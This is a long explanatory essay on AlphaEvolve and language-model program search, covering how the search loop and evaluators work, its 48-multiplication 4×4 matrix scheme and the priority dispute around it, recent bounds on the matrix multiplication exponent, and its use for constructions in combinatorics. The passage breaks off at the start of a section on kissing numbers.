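# AlphaEvolve and language-model program search as evidence that science can be automated before general intelligence

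## How language-model program search works and what its discoveries are said to show

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms and mathematical objects by having a large language model rewrite computer programs. Separate code runs and scores each new program, and the system bases its next attempts on those that scored well. The announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (May 14, 2025), reported results including a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method, and better answers to roughly a fifth of the more than 50 open mathematical problems the system was tried on. A scheduling rule it found had already been running in Google's data centers for over a year.

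AlphaEvolve improved on decades-old results, but people chose the problems and wrote the scoring code, and it could not have run a laboratory. These results raise the question of whether AI can automate science before it reaches general competence, meaning the ability to do most intellectual work a person can do, including choosing problems and judging results without an automatic score.

The strong claim is that these discoveries show that science as a whole can be automated before machines have general intelligence, and that mathematics and computing are the first fields where this has happened. The limited claim is that the discoveries show only that AI can automate discovery where answers are easy to verify. On this view, they tell us little about fields in which scoring a candidate answer requires an experiment, a long wait or an expert's judgement.

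Verification is easy when a program can check or score a candidate answer automatically, quickly and reliably, even if the answer was hard to find, as with a sudoku. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper on AlphaEvolve's predecessor FunSearch, describe such problems as easy to evaluate and hard to solve. An essay on the AI researcher Jason Wei's website, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, breaks the condition into five parts: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score comes in degrees, so candidates can be ranked. As an example of the opposite, the essay gives a new diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which takes years to test.

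The essay predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify, and expects a "jagged edge of intelligence" as a result. Google DeepMind had wider hopes for its method, including in materials science and drug discovery, but also described it as a method for problems whose solution is an algorithm that a machine can verify. The difference between the two claims depends on how much of science meets that restriction.

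### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

In program search, a language model writes and rewrites programs to find a good answer, and the system runs and scores each one. The technical white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how its authors' version works.

The user starts by supplying a complete program that does the task, even if badly. Its functions can simply return constants. Comment lines mark the beginning and end of the blocks of code that the system may change, and it can change only those blocks. The user also writes the evaluator, the code that runs and scores each candidate program. In AlphaEvolve this is usually a Python function called `evaluate` that returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. For a mathematical problem, the function can be very short because it may only need to run the program, check that the object it produced obeys the rules,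 and return the object's size. The user can add instructions in plain language, equations, or whole papers as background.

From there the search loop, which is the software around the model, runs by itself. It draws one program from its database as the parent and several others as inspiration, puts them in a prompt with their scores, and asks the model for an improvement. The model replies with an edit that gives a passage to find and the text to replace it with. The loop applies the edit to the parent, runs the resulting child program through the evaluator, and stores the child in the database with its score. The cycle then repeats, with many cycles running in parallel. In the 2025 work, a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the edits, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro contributed occasional better ones.

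The white paper illustrates the exchange with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt shows an earlier version with an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one with 0.862. The model's reply first explains briefly that the network is small and should be enlarged, with precautions against overfitting. It then gives two code replacements. One increases the network from three blocks to six, and the other replaces the training algorithm with a similar one. It hardly matters whether the reasoning is sound, because what happens to the new program depends only on its score. As long as the evaluator is right, a bad suggestion only wastes some computing time.

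The language model does not learn during a run. Any gains are stored in the database, and Novikov and colleagues leave it to future work to train the model on them.

Some new programs are broken and others are plainly worse than their parents, so running the full test on every one would waste computing time. The user can therefore set up what the white paper calls an evaluation cascade. Each new program is first run on a small scale to weed out the faulty ones, then tested on increasingly difficult cases, advancing only if it did well enough on all the earlier stages. The final test can therefore be demanding, and the team considers it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, provided that many machines share the work.

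Evaluators can also return several scores. The team found that optimizing for several often improves the one the user cares about, perhaps because programs that score well on different measures are built differently, which gives the model more varied material. For qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity, a second call to a language model can grade the program. That grade is a model's output rather than a check, so the more a project relies on it, the less it relies on easy verification.

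### Keeping variety in the database

A loop that always edited its best program would tend to get stuck, because eventually no small edit would improve that program, while a very different program that is currently worse might have led to a better one. The database therefore has to balance improving the best programs with keeping different ones. Novikov and colleagues say that its design draws on two older ideas, MAP-Elites and island populations.

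Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain MAP-Elites with robots. To search for fast robots, the algorithm uses a grid with height along one side and weight along the other, and keeps the fastest robot found so far in each cell. At each step, it picks a cell at random, alters a copy of the robot in it, and measures the new robot's height, weight and speed. The new robot goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A tall, heavy robot is compared only with other tall, heavy robots, so a mediocre design is kept if it is the best of its kind. Its descendants may later be the fastest in a different cell. For programs the grid needs other features, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples.

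FunSearch, developed by Romera-Paredes and colleagues, keeps its programs varied by dividing its database into separate populations called islands. All the islands begin with the same program and then evolve separately, with each prompt drawing on only one island. Every four hours, the system empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each one from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island, so that stalled searches are replaced by new ones with a better starting point.

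Within an island, FunSearch groups together programs with identical scores on all the test inputs. It picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a setting called temperature. All groups have similar chances at a high temperature, but the highest-scoring group is picked nearly every time at a low one. The temperature falls steadily as the island accumulates programs and then jumps back up, so the search alternates between sampling widely and concentrating on the highest-scoring groups. Within the chosen group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

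### A small example: a graph without short cycles

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including Terence Tao, study AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They introduce the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between them. The goal is to draw as many edges as possible between 50 vertices without making a triangle or a cycle of length four.

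A graph with 50 vertices and no triangles or four-cycles can have at most 175 edges. No two neighbours of a vertex can be joined by an edge, which would make a triangle, or share another neighbour, which would make a four-cycle. The vertex, its neighbours and their other neighbours are therefore all different, so there are at most 50 of them. If every vertex has seven edges, these add up to exactly 1 + 7 + 7×6 = 50 vertices, and the graph has 50×7/2 = 175 edges. *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search* (Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues, 2023) gives a general upper bound of n√(n−1)/2 edges for n vertices and reports that exact answers were then known only up to 53 vertices.

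The ordinary approach is to change a graph one edge at a time. Each graph's score is its number of edges minus its numbers of triangles and four-cycles. Mehrabian and colleagues prove that no graph scores above the maximum number of edges possible without triangles or four-cycles, so the search can safely pass through graphs that contain them. A graph with 50 vertices has 1,225 pairs of vertices, and each step adds or removes the edge between one pair, choosing a change that raises the score. When no change does, the search stops, often at a poor graph. Tabu search, an old method, continues anyway without undoing the last few changes. The team used it to beat the published records for every size from 64 to 134 vertices, mainly by starting from good smaller graphs. A neural network trained to guide the search did no better than tabu search. Still, only one of the team's runs reached 411 edges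 at 96 vertices.

Program search can look instead for a program that builds the graph. The best graph on 50 vertices, which Alan Hoffman and Robert Singleton discovered, has a very short recipe. It starts with five pentagons and five pentagrams. The figures of each kind are numbered from 0 to 4, and so are the corners in order around each figure. The recipe then connects corner j of pentagon h to corner h×i+j of pentagram i, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. The figures have 50 edges, and these connections add another 125.

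Suppose that a program in the database had the rule h+i+j instead. It also draws 175 edges, but they form 500 four-cycles, so the score is −325. Changing one plus sign to a multiplication sign raises the score to 175. Turning the first graph into the second edge by edge, without renumbering the corners, requires removing 105 edges and adding 105 others, and the score may not improve along the way.

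Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs may require thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than flipping edges in a graph, though each call to a language model takes vastly more computation than a flip. Many different programs can produce the same good graph, while the many irregular graphs where edge-flipping gets stuck may have no short program that produces them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues make a similar point about FunSearch, which found a program a few lines long that generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors. Both groups offer this explanation as plausible rather than proven, and program search helps only where the answer has some pattern.

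Brute force is hard to beat when answers have little pattern and scores take almost no time to compute. AlphaEvolve's search mode uses it by evolving programs that search for a graph instead of building one directly. Each program receives the best graph so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. The program's score is the score of the best graph it finds. The program might flip edges as before, but with a cleverer rule for escaping dead ends. One slow call to the language model therefore starts a fast search through millions of graphs.

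Programs that search broadly tend to do best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do best later. Several such programs often produce the final graph in sequence, each starting from the previous one's result. Georgiev and colleagues used search mode by default when they wanted a good object and did not need a readable method for constructing it. The programs are hard to interpret, but this does not make the graph harder to check.

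A graph found in any of these ways is a construction, an explicit mathematical object whose existence proves a bound. It shows that 175 edges are possible. Proving that 176 are impossible required an argument about every graph on 50 vertices, which a search for examples cannot supply.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

In genetic programming, a decades-old technique, a computer keeps a population of programs, alters them at random or splices two together, and retains the new programs that perform better. Its weak point was that researchers had to design the kinds of alteration by hand for each problem, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that good general-purpose ones remained difficult to find.

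*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to propose changes to programs. The training data for code models includes many examples of people revising programs, so the models can approximate the changes a person would be likely to make. Combined with the search algorithm MAP-Elites, the method produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that generate walking robots in a simulated world called Sodarace, which was not in the original model's training data. However, the robots were a test of the method and did not solve an open problem.

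FunSearch took that step in December 2023, with new results on an open problem in combinatorics. It kept most of the program fixed and evolved a single function, such as the one that decides which point to add next to a growing set. Each prompt showed the model two earlier versions of the function, sorted by score, and asked it to write a third. Producing these results required about a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, and Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

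| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function, 10 to 20 lines at most | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | none | better results |
| Material in the prompt | earlier solutions only | extensive context and feedback |
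| Scores to optimize | one | several |

These are the developers' descriptions of how their two systems typically behave, not results from running both on the same problem. The rows on scoring time and samples are best read together. A million candidates at 20 minutes each take about 330,000 hours of computing, and so do 3,300 candidates at 100 hours each, though on different hardware. A system that needs fewer attempts can use more computing to test each one, so whether a test is practical depends on how many attempts the system needs. More problems therefore became suitable for program search between 2023 and 2025, although the problems themselves had not changed.

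Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation. They exclude tasks that require manual experimentation, and they note that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be run automatically or simulated. FunSearch had a narrower range. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wanted a score that reflects gradual improvement, and they excluded theorem proving because they saw no way to usefully score an incomplete proof.

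Even where an evaluator is possible, someone has to work out what it should reward. On average, Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours to set up a mathematical problem. But according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring that would steer the system to valid solutions. Both can be true because a first evaluator can be quick to write and still turn out to reward the wrong thing.

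Google made AlphaEvolve available to all Google Cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). Customers still supply the starting program and the evaluator. The evaluator runs on the customer's side (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

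## Faster matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. People have worked on this problem since 1969, by hand and with several kinds of software, so the result can be compared with many earlier ones.

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, one pairs each row of A with each column of B, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds up the results. For 2×2 matrices, the top-left entry of the product is a11·b11 + a12·b21, where a12 is the number in row 1 and column 2 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the product takes eight. Multiplying two n×n matrices this way takes n³ multiplications. Computer graphics and neural networks depend on matrix multiplication, so even a small reduction in that number is interesting.

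### Strassen's seven multiplications

In 1969 Volker Strassen found that seven multiplications are enough for the 2×2 case. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, write the method out as follows:

- p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

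The four entries of the product C are then sums and differences of these seven numbers:

- c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7
- c12 = p3 + p5
- c21 = p2 + p4
- c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6

Expanding the brackets confirms it. In c12, for example, p3 gives a11·b12 − a11·b22 and p5 gives a11·b22 + a12·b22. The a11·b22 terms cancel, leaving the correct entry, a11·b12 + a12·b22.

Strassen's method saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs four. That makes it slower for single numbers, but it is useful because the entries can themselves be matrices. If we cut a 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks, the same formulas work on the blocks, since they never swap the order of an a and a b. Seven block products with seven multiplications each make 49, compared with 64 for the ordinary method. The larger the blocks, the longer a multiplication takes relative to an addition.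 For matrices with 1,024 rows, Strassen's method repeated ten times takes about 282 million multiplications, and the ordinary method takes about 1.07 billion.

Doubling the number of rows therefore multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows like n raised to the power log₂7. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) derives this exponent, which is just under 2.808, from the seven products. A scheme that multiplies k×k matrices with r multiplications gives the exponent log r / log k. A 4×4 scheme with 49 multiplications gives the same exponent as Strassen's, and one with 48 gives a lower exponent.

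### Tensor rank

If A, B and their product C are 2×2 matrices, each has four entries, so there are 64 ways to choose one entry from each. The matrix multiplication tensor is a three-dimensional table with a cell for each choice. A cell holds 1 if the product of the chosen entries of A and B is one of the terms added to get the chosen entry of C, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1.

Each multiplication in a scheme can be written as three lists of four coefficients. The first list gives the coefficient of each entry of A in the first bracket, the second does the same for B in the second bracket, and the third gives the coefficient of the product in each entry of C. For p1 all three lists are (1, 0, 0, 1), because p1 uses a11 and a22, b11 and b22, and contributes to c11 and c22. Multiplying every combination of one coefficient from each list gives a table of the same shape as the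 tensor. Strassen's scheme works because its seven tables add up to the tensor. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it, which is seven for 2×2 matrices.

A computer checks a scheme by adding up what the products contribute to each cell. The cell for a11, b22 and c11 must hold 0, because a11b22 is not part of the top-left entry. In Strassen's scheme, p1 contributes 1 to this cell, p5 contributes −1, and the other five products contribute nothing, so the total is 0. The computer checks the remaining 63 cells the same way.

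For 4×4 matrices there are 16×16×16 = 4,096 cells, and each gives an equation. A scheme with 48 multiplications has 48×3×16 = 2,304 coefficients to choose, and every equation adds up 48 products of three coefficients. A proposed answer is easy to check by substituting it into the equations, but nobody has a reliable method for solving them. Novikov and colleagues point out that even for 3×3 matrices, the smallest possible number of multiplications is unknown after decades of work. The best anyone has found is 23.

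### What AlphaEvolve found

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for schemes like the one with 48 products, rather than writing the products down itself. The starting program uses gradient descent, a standard method. It fills the lists with random numbers, measures how far the resulting tables are from the tensor, shifts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Such a search often gets stuck, and it may settle on numbers that only nearly solve the equations.

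The evaluator ran each evolved program on a set of matrix formats from several random starting points. It scored the program on the lowest number of multiplications reached for each format and the share of starting points that reached it. The number of multiplications is a whole number and rarely changes, so including the share lets the search detect smaller improvements. For example, a program that reaches 49 multiplications more often than its parent gets a better score, even if 49 is the lowest number for both. The evaluator rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before testing the scheme, to rule out schemes that were only approximately correct.

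Novikov and colleagues compare a starting program with the version that evolved from it through 15 successive changes. The evolved version adds random noise to the coefficients and the target, and it occasionally replaces coefficients with random values, which helps it escape dead ends. It shrinks very large coefficients, using a threshold that rises and falls in cycles. It also penalizes coefficients that are far from whole or half numbers, and the penalty gradually grows during the run. Most of these are familiar techniques from neural network training, and the evaluator selected the combination that worked here.

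People had steered the search in two ways. The team's prompt asked for solutions close to whole numbers, so the idea behind the penalty came partly from the team. The starting program in the published comparison also already used complex numbers (x + yi, where i² = −1). The search found the 4×4 record and most of the others without further help, but for some formats the team got better results by putting its own ideas into the starting program.

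For 14 formats, AlphaEvolve improved on the previous record listed in the white paper. The table gives some of these formats, with the exponent each scheme implies. A scheme for rectangular matrices also implies an exponent, because using it in three orientations produces a scheme for square matrices.

| Format | Previous best listed | AlphaEvolve | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×4 by 4×5 | 33 | 32 | 2.8185 |
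| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 | 2.7982 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 | 2.8052 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 | 2.7925 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 | 2.8197 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 | 2.8163 |

The 14 improvements are not all independent. A 4×4 by 4×8 product is two 4×4 products side by side, so its reduction from 98 multiplications to 96 follows from the 48-multiplication algorithm for 4×4 matrices.

Outsiders could check the main result. A user on the chat forum for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, wrote a program to compare AlphaEvolve's products with the ordinary formula, and reported that standard algebra software takes a few seconds to simplify the expressions. A formal proof in Lean was more awkward because the automatic simplifier did not seem to apply the rule i² = −1.

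### Who reached 48 first

Three earlier kinds of result come close to the 48 or equal it, and only one of them affects AlphaEvolve's priority.

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022 that learned by trial and error to build such schemes, found one for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. It works in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, but gives wrong answers with ordinary numbers. In modulo 2, the two sides of each equation may differ by an even number, so a cell that should hold 1 may hold 3 or −1.

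Other schemes use fewer than 49 multiplications on ordinary numbers, but, as Novikov and colleagues note, they do not correspond to decompositions of the tensor and cannot handle larger matrices block by block. One old scheme uses the identity a1·b1 + a2·b2 = (a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) − a1·a2 − b1·b2. Since a1·a2 depends only on a row of A and b1·b2 only on a column of B, the scheme computes each once and reuses it. For 4×4 matrices it needs 48 multiplications: 32 for the entries, eight for the rows and eight for the columns. It fails for matrix blocks because expanding the brackets produces b2·a2 where the formula needs a2·b2, and the order of multiplication generally matters for blocks.

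The third case is more serious. In their May 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices. A year earlier, a Russian journal had accepted a paper that reports one, *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (Kaporin, 2024). Igor Kaporin, of the Russian Academy of Sciences, used symmetries of the matrix multiplication tensor to reduce the number of unknowns and equations several-fold, then solved the smaller system over the complex numbers with a specialized numerical solver. A companion paper, *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024), also reports a 48-multiplication scheme, along with a 32-multiplication scheme for 2×4 by 4×5 matrices, another number the white paper lists as new.

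So a person with a good idea about symmetry and a conventional solver had already reached 48 multiplications without a language model. AlphaEvolve's result is still a discovery, but it was not the first of its kind. The announcement emphasized the 56-year gap since Strassen, but that gap had already closed in 2024. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, which presents the search for 47 as an open problem, still mistakenly credits AlphaEvolve with the first complex scheme.

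### Complex numbers and practical value

In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) doubted that AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme was worth much in practice. He pointed out that most matrices people want to multiply contain real numbers, but the scheme introduces complex ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so the total is 50 if only one of the 48 products is complex and 144 if all of them are. The scheme therefore needs more multiplications than Strassen's 49 unless the matrices are complex to begin with.

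That part of the objection stood for only a few weeks. Later in June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, turned AlphaEvolve's scheme into one that uses only rational numbers. They relied on the fact that a scheme can take many equivalent forms. For any fixed invertible matrices X, Y and Z,

(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹.

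One can therefore transform A and B, apply the scheme, and undo the transformation at the end. Since X, Y and Z are constants, this changes the coefficients in the brackets but not the number of multiplications. Dumas and colleagues show that a transformation containing i fills Strassen's scheme with complex numbers, although the scheme doesn't need them. They asked whether AlphaEvolve's scheme might also be a simple one that had been transformed, and used its symmetries and "educated guesses" to find a suitable transformation. The resulting scheme works in any number system in which one can divide by 2. In a separate note they did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4 by 4×7 matrices.

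Moran and colleagues later replaced the guesswork with a systematic method that either finds a rational form of a complex scheme or proves that none exists. The method recovers the rational forms of AlphaEvolve's schemes, but it proves that Kaporin's 48-multiplication scheme has no equivalent with real coefficients. The two 48-multiplication schemes are therefore different, because any equivalent of AlphaEvolve's would also have a real form. AlphaEvolve did not simply reproduce a published answer, and its scheme is the one that led to a 48-multiplication scheme for real matrices.

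However, no version has whole-number coefficients. The three lists for each of the 48 products can be arranged as 4×4 matrices and multiplied into a single matrix. Moran and colleagues multiply two of these 48 matrices together and add up the diagonal of the result. Changing X, Y and Z does not affect this sum. If all the coefficients were whole numbers, the sum would be a whole number too, but for one pair it is 1/2.

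Without complex numbers, the scheme's remaining drawback is its extra additions. In the version with the fewest additions and scalings that Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) count directly in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, one round on a matrix cut into 16 blocks takes 341 of these operations. Two rounds of Strassen's method, as written above, take 198. The scheme therefore uses 143 more block operations to avoid one block multiplication. For blocks with m rows, an ordinary multiplication takes about 2m³ steps and an addition takes m², so the two methods take the same number of steps when m is about 72, or when the full matrix has roughly 290 rows. Above that size the scheme takes fewer steps in theory, but it saves at most one multiplication in 49, about 2%, per round. Computers also spend time moving data, and Moran and colleagues note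 that fast schemes are often slower in practice than the ordinary method.

Rounding errors are another concern, since computers store most numbers only approximately and fast schemes tend to magnify the errors. The 2026 paper by Dumas and colleagues is mainly about this problem. Its new variant of the 48-multiplication scheme was almost always the most accurate of the fast schemes they compared on random matrices. In theory, whether the variant has a better error bound than Strassen's scheme depends on how one measures the size of the input matrices. The variant's bound grows with an exponent of 2.386, compared with 2.772 for Strassen's, if size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If size is the largest entry, Strassen's bound is better, with an exponent of 3.585 compared with 3.904.

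Davis also questioned the theoretical interest of the result, and this objection holds up well. Applying the 4×4 scheme repeatedly to larger and larger matrices gives an exponent of log 48 / log 4, or about 2.7925. The best theoretical methods are near 2.37, and theory had already beaten 2.7925 by 1979, when Bini and colleagues proved a bound of 2.7799. Many of the later methods are faster only for matrices of astronomical size, so searching for good small schemes is still worthwhile, though not as a way to set theoretical records.

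### Rival methods and the search for 47

Methods without language models remain competitive on small formats. In the table above, AlphaEvolve only matches the record of 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices, which Jakob Moosbauer and Michael Poole found with a flip graph. The search involves no learning. It starts from a correct scheme and makes small random rewrites that keep it correct. For example, if two products share the same bracket of a's, a rewrite can shift part of one product into the other without changing the total. After enough rewrites, two products sometimes merge into one, which lowers the count.

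Moosbauer and Poole's 6×6 scheme gives an exponent of 2.8075. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) lowered this to 2.8019 by using special features of the scheme that give a better exponent than the number of multiplications alone. That is still higher than the 2.7925 from AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme.

The University of Lille's catalogue entry *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, which includes work from 2026, still lists 48 as the best known rank for 4×4 matrices. It also lists a rational variant from that year that needs less computation. Epoch AI lists finding a scheme with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem. It considers 48 unlikely to be the minimum and says few people believe it is. A scheme with 47 multiplications would lower the exponent to about 2.777.

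Under Epoch AI's rules, a program can do all the judging for this problem. Solvers must submit the coefficients as exact fractions or exact algebraic numbers. The program rejects even "0.5", because a decimal might hide a rounding error. Epoch AI also warns that someone might find a scheme with 47 multiplications just by using more computing power, and that mathematicians would then learn nothing from it. An evaluator for this problem can verify a scheme but cannot reward an explanation of why the scheme exists.

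### Lowering the theoretical exponent

In 2026 AlphaEvolve also contributed to the theoretical record. The matrix multiplication exponent, ω (omega), is the lowest exponent that any method can approach as matrices grow without limit. It cannot be below 2, since writing down the answer for n × n matrices takes n² steps. Many researchers hope that it equals 2. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021).

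Nobody lowers the bound on ω by writing down a scheme for small matrices any more. All the improvements of the past 40 years use what researchers call the laser method, which works indirectly. Suppose that a large tensor costs about 2^C multiplications to compute. By setting some of its variables to zero, one can make it fall apart into 2^E separate matrix products, each with matrices of 2^M rows. On average, each of these products costs at most 2^(C−E). Multiplying matrices of that size costs about 2^(Mω), and so

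ω ≤ (C − E) / M.

Strictly, C, E and M are growth rates for ever larger versions of the tensor, but the reasoning is the same. The difficulty is choosing which variables to keep. Keeping more of them gives more or larger products, but the products may then overlap. In the latest form of the method, which Duan, Wu and Zhou introduced in 2023, this choice becomes an optimization problem over a large collection of probabilities. Any set of probabilities that satisfies the constraints proves a bound on ω, even if it is far from optimal. The problem therefore suits program search for the same reason as the search for schemes does, with the added advantage that the score is continuous and so reflects every small gain.

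In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The team included Josh Alman, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Renfei Zhou, who had all worked on the previous record. They first improved the existing method without AlphaEvolve. The method breaks the tensor down in levels, and using more levels allows better bounds but makes the problem grow extremely fast. The previous record used three levels, with about 25,000 adjustable numbers. The team reorganized the calculation to run in parallel on graphics processors and went to four levels, with about 7 million numbers. They then designed a gradient descent method that used machine learning techniques to keep the probabilities valid. These changes alone lowered the bound by about 0.000097.

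AlphaEvolve then modified the optimization program. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one processor, starting from the best solution its parent had found, and its score was the bound on ω that it reached. The changes brought the total gain to about 1.62 ten-thousandths, so AlphaEvolve's share was roughly 40%. This is a real contribution to a famous problem, but people had supplied the theorem, the four-level formulation and a working optimizer. The comparison also does not show how much further the human-designed optimizer would have got with the same additional computing time.

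To certify the result, the team rounded the solution to exact fractions and recalculated everything, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could only make the bound worse.

Dupont and colleagues describe the gain as similar in size to most of those since 1990. They expect that the same approach can produce further modest gains, but that larger ones will probably require new mathematical ideas. In the terms of the limited claim, AlphaEvolve could improve a search within a framework that gives every attempt a numerical score. Inventing the next framework is a different task, and a new idea may take years to lead to any bound.

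Others soon built on these modest gains. The table shows selected bounds from a longer list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026).

| Year | Work | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 |
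| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | BSD | 2.371169353 |
| October 2026 | Zadeh | 2.37115924 |

On October 5, 2026, a developer named BSD released a certificate, a file of exact numbers that proves the bound, without an accompanying paper. The release is titled "Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with a MacBook and a proof assistant". If the title is accurate, the hardware was modest, but the title leaves open whether a language model helped.

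Reza Zadeh of Matroid published a smaller bound a day later. Zadeh kept the four levels but let many parts of the problem share numbers, which reduced the count from about 7 million to 212,820. The main obstacle was that rare parts of the construction had almost no influence on the direction of the search. Zadeh rescaled the numbers to compensate and used an optimizer that estimates both the slope and how it changes. A separate correction kept competing constraints in balance, since the tightest one determines the bound. In the resulting solution, C is about 22.459, E about 8.106 and M about 6.053, and (C − E)/M gives the new record. Anyone can confirm it offline with a short program that needs only standard Python.

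Zadeh acknowledges help from generative AI tools with the numerical exploration, the software and the manuscript, and drew on notes that Eric Naslund circulated. The paper describes no automated program search. Within two months, a researcher with AI assistance had improved on the bound that AlphaEvolve helped to set, using a smaller version of the same problem. The further gain was about a ninth as large as the one in August. For matrices with a million rows, and ignoring all other overhead, it would reduce the work by about 0.02%.

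## New bounds in combinatorics, geometry and analysis

Most of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are constructions, like the 175-edge graph. A construction proves that a result is possible, but not that a better one is impossible. For example, placing six coins around another of the same size, all touching it, proves that six can fit. Proving that seven can't fit requires an argument about every arrangement. The directions from the central coin to any two of its neighbours differ by at least 60 degrees, so at most six neighbours fit in a full turn.

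A program can easily check and measure such an object, but, as with matrix multiplication, the score sometimes has to be finer-grained than the quantity in the theorem. For example, Georgiev and colleagues studied how many cylinders can all touch one another. They scored arrangements by the distances between the cylinders instead of counting the ones that touched, which gave better results sooner.

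### Two surveys of open problems

In their May 2025 white paper, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known construction for about 20% of the 50-odd problems and matched it on about 75%, which leaves roughly 5% where it fell short. A match is often the best possible outcome, since many of the known constructions are probably optimal. The team chose problems on which a construction could make progress, so these percentages are not a success rate for mathematics as a whole.

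Ernest Davis, who had also doubted the practical value of the matrix result, asked why the team had not published its failures. Without them, outsiders could not tell which kinds of problems the method fails on. The second survey, by Georgiev and colleagues, addresses this by reporting on everything the team tried, however briefly. It covers 67 problems, some of them already solved. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer in most cases, found a better one in several, and fell short of it in others.

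AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements in a smooth score led towards a good answer, and it sometimes struggled when they did not. The team expected others to improve on its new bounds, and noted that others had already improved on some of the results announced in May.

### One more sphere in 11 dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, in a given number of dimensions. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether it was 12 or 13 in three dimensions. It is 12, but a proof took more than two centuries. The exact number is known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew that the number in 11 dimensions was between 592 and 868.

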